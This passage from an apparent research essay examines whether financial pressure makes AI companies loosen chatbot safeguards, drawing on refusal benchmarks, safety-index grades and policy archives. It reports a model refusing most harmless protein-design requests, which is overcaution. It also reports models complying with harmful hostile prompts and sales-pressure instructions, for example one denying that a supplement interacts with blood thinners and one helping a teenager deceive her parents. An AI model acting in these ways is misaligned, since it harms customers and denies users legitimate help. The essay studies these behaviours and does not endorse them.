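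The table's most serious gap is that it leaves out periods with no known change in safeguards. OpenAI fell short of its revenue plan in the autumn of 2026 without any known loosening, which counts against the hypothesis but has no row. The table also omits the many quarters in which Google and Anthropic had plenty of money and, as far as anyone knows, left their chatbots' everyday limits alone. Those quarters would count in the hypothesis's favour. Without both kinds of period, the table cannot show how often pressure leads to a loosening.

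### Other explanations for the same changes

If competition causes loosening, both rich and poor companies should relax their rules soon after a rival does. The best example concerns catastrophic risks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Their finances differed too much for a shortage of money to explain this. There is less evidence for everyday behaviour. OpenAI announced its plan for erotica a few months after Grok's flirtatious companions appeared, but then abandoned it.

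Political pressure should produce changes soon after elections or new laws, including on subjects that bring in little revenue. OpenAI relaxed its rules in February 2025, about three weeks after a new American president took office. It justified the change in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) as a defence of "intellectual freedom" and also cited feedback from users. Other changes went unannounced. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots every two weeks to repeat encyclopaedia text on 421 topics. GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September 2025, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on sending abortion drugs by post. The timing may be a coincidence, but a missed revenue target is unlikely to explain that refusal.

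If a company loosened its chatbot's safeguards because users complained about needless refusals, the chatbot should refuse fewer harmless requests but still refuse dangerous ones. The same should be true if better safety technique explains the change, but in that case the company should also have introduced a more precise safeguard beforehand. A company that was simply desperate for users might relax both useful and useless limits.

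GPT-5 is a test of both explanations. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced outright refusal in its written rules with "safe completion", or helping as far as is safe. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than an earlier model, GPT-4.1, on almost every topic. But Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 726 hostile prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, and GPT-5 gave harmful replies more often. Claude 4.5 also gave harmful replies more often than Claude 3.5, while models from Mistral and Alibaba became slightly safer. The paper's figures for the size of these shifts are inconsistent, so they are good evidence only of direction. GPT-5 seems to have become stricter about flattery and looser about harmful requests, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly.

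If an owner's opinions shape a product's safeguards, they should do so whatever the company earns, and an owner with strong views should keep a change even when it costs money. This explanation fits Musk's companies well. It explains less about OpenAI, which loosened some safeguards and tightened others under the same chief executive.

If regulation and lawsuits drive safeguards, rich and poor companies should tighten them at about the same time, mainly to protect the people courts and legislators are worried about. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI all tightened their limits for teenagers, although Meta was thriving and the other two were under financial pressure. Legal pressure best explains this. Because Character.AI and OpenAI faced legal and financial pressure at the same time, the legal pressure could have hidden a real tendency for financial pressure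 to loosen safeguards.

### Archives of written rules

A larger study could start with published policies, which are easy to date. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would post new versions of its Model Spec in a public repository. Anthropic keeps superseded rules online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024). Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, followed 141 documents from 48 services between September 2023 and December 2025. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen also covers social media, so researchers could use it to compare the two industries.

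Policy archives are weakest where funding stress is probably most common. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms, found that most offer no access to earlier versions of their policies. Grok was the only one with a public archive of its terms.

Written rules can also be a misleading guide to when a product's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. If OpenAI relaxed a rule in January, missed a financial target in February and released the more permissive model in March, the loosening would come before the pressure in the policy archive but after it in tests of the product. The same article cites a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. Removing that commitment after a bad quarter would suggest that financial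 pressure had influenced the rules.

### Repeated tests of the products

Tests avoid that problem if researchers ask each new model the same questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and, as the riskiest, either a toxin or a protein from a germ under especially strict controls. A well-judged safeguard refuses many of the riskiest requests and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two refusal rates is a useful score.

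| Model | Harmless requests refused | Riskiest requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 67 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 67 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 23 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 79 points |

Claude became much stricter while Anthropic's revenue was rising fast, but most of the extra refusals blocked harmless work. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded this as a large gain in safety. Grok, whose photo editor was very permissive about sexual content, was the best of the 19 at distinguishing the riskiest biology requests from harmless ones. A company's strictness about biology therefore doesn't reliably predict its strictness about sex, and neither test measures whether a chatbot flatters lonely people.

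Comparing models from different companies is also less informative than comparing models from the same company. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families, so a sudden change within one family deserves attention.

Researchers also have to test the product that people use. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model in its app refused in all 15 attempts to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups. When the researchers used the same version through its API, the connection that software developers use, it scored the claim every time. A study that used the app before a bad quarter and the API afterwards could report a loosening that never happened.

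OpenAI also tests how well its successive models follow the Model Spec and reports broad improvement. It acknowledges that the results slightly favour newer models because it judged the older ones against rules written after their release.

### Safety grades

Safety indexes already score each company, but they are a poor measure of whether safeguards have loosened. Seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

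| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Finances in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Record funding |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | New funding, but missed sales targets |
| Meta | D | D+ | Large profits |
| xAI | D | F | Large losses, ample funding |

OpenAI's lower grade fits the hypothesis, but a shortage of cash does not explain xAI's larger fall. Both grades could have fallen for reasons unrelated to finances. The institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire.

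The index comes out only twice a year, and much of it covers governance, disclosure and extreme risks. The institute acknowledges that its section on current harms relies heavily on standard tests, which detect little of the self-harm and delusions that chatbots may encourage.

### When a business tells a chatbot to sell

A chatbot's behaviour can also become less safe without any change to its developer's rules. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models as assistants for invented businesses selling products such as food supplements, investments and holidays. The most profitable products were also the most likely to harm the customer. Each of the 32 scenarios had five versions of the business's standing instructions. The mildest asked the assistant only to help customers, while the harshest told it that revenue was the only measure of success and to leave out any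 warning that might put a buyer off.

One AI model played the customer, and another scored the assistant from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (complied fully with harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures, GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of cases, and the other six models had them in 17% to 41%. Grok 4.1, for example, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Five of the eight models complied more readily when the possible harm was more serious.

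Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, but people who scored 100 of the conversations largely agreed with it, and two other AI judges favoured Claude by similar margins. The failure rates are less certain. The paper reports them for the harshest instructions, but 32 scenarios and eight models make only 256 conversations at that level, which would produce about 56 failures at these rates. The paper counts more than 350 failures across all levels, which is hard to reconcile unless each scenario ran several times. Some failures had nothing to do with sales pressure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria and deceive her parents about it under the mildest instructions, which told the model to put safety first.

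The experiment varied a business's instructions to a model but did not include the finances of the model's developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during its "code red", but the study tested no earlier OpenAI model, so the low failure rate doesn't show that pressure left the model's safeguards intact. A developer that needed revenue could write similar sales instructions for its own chatbot. OpenAI has promised never to use such instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but it could still let its business customers write them.
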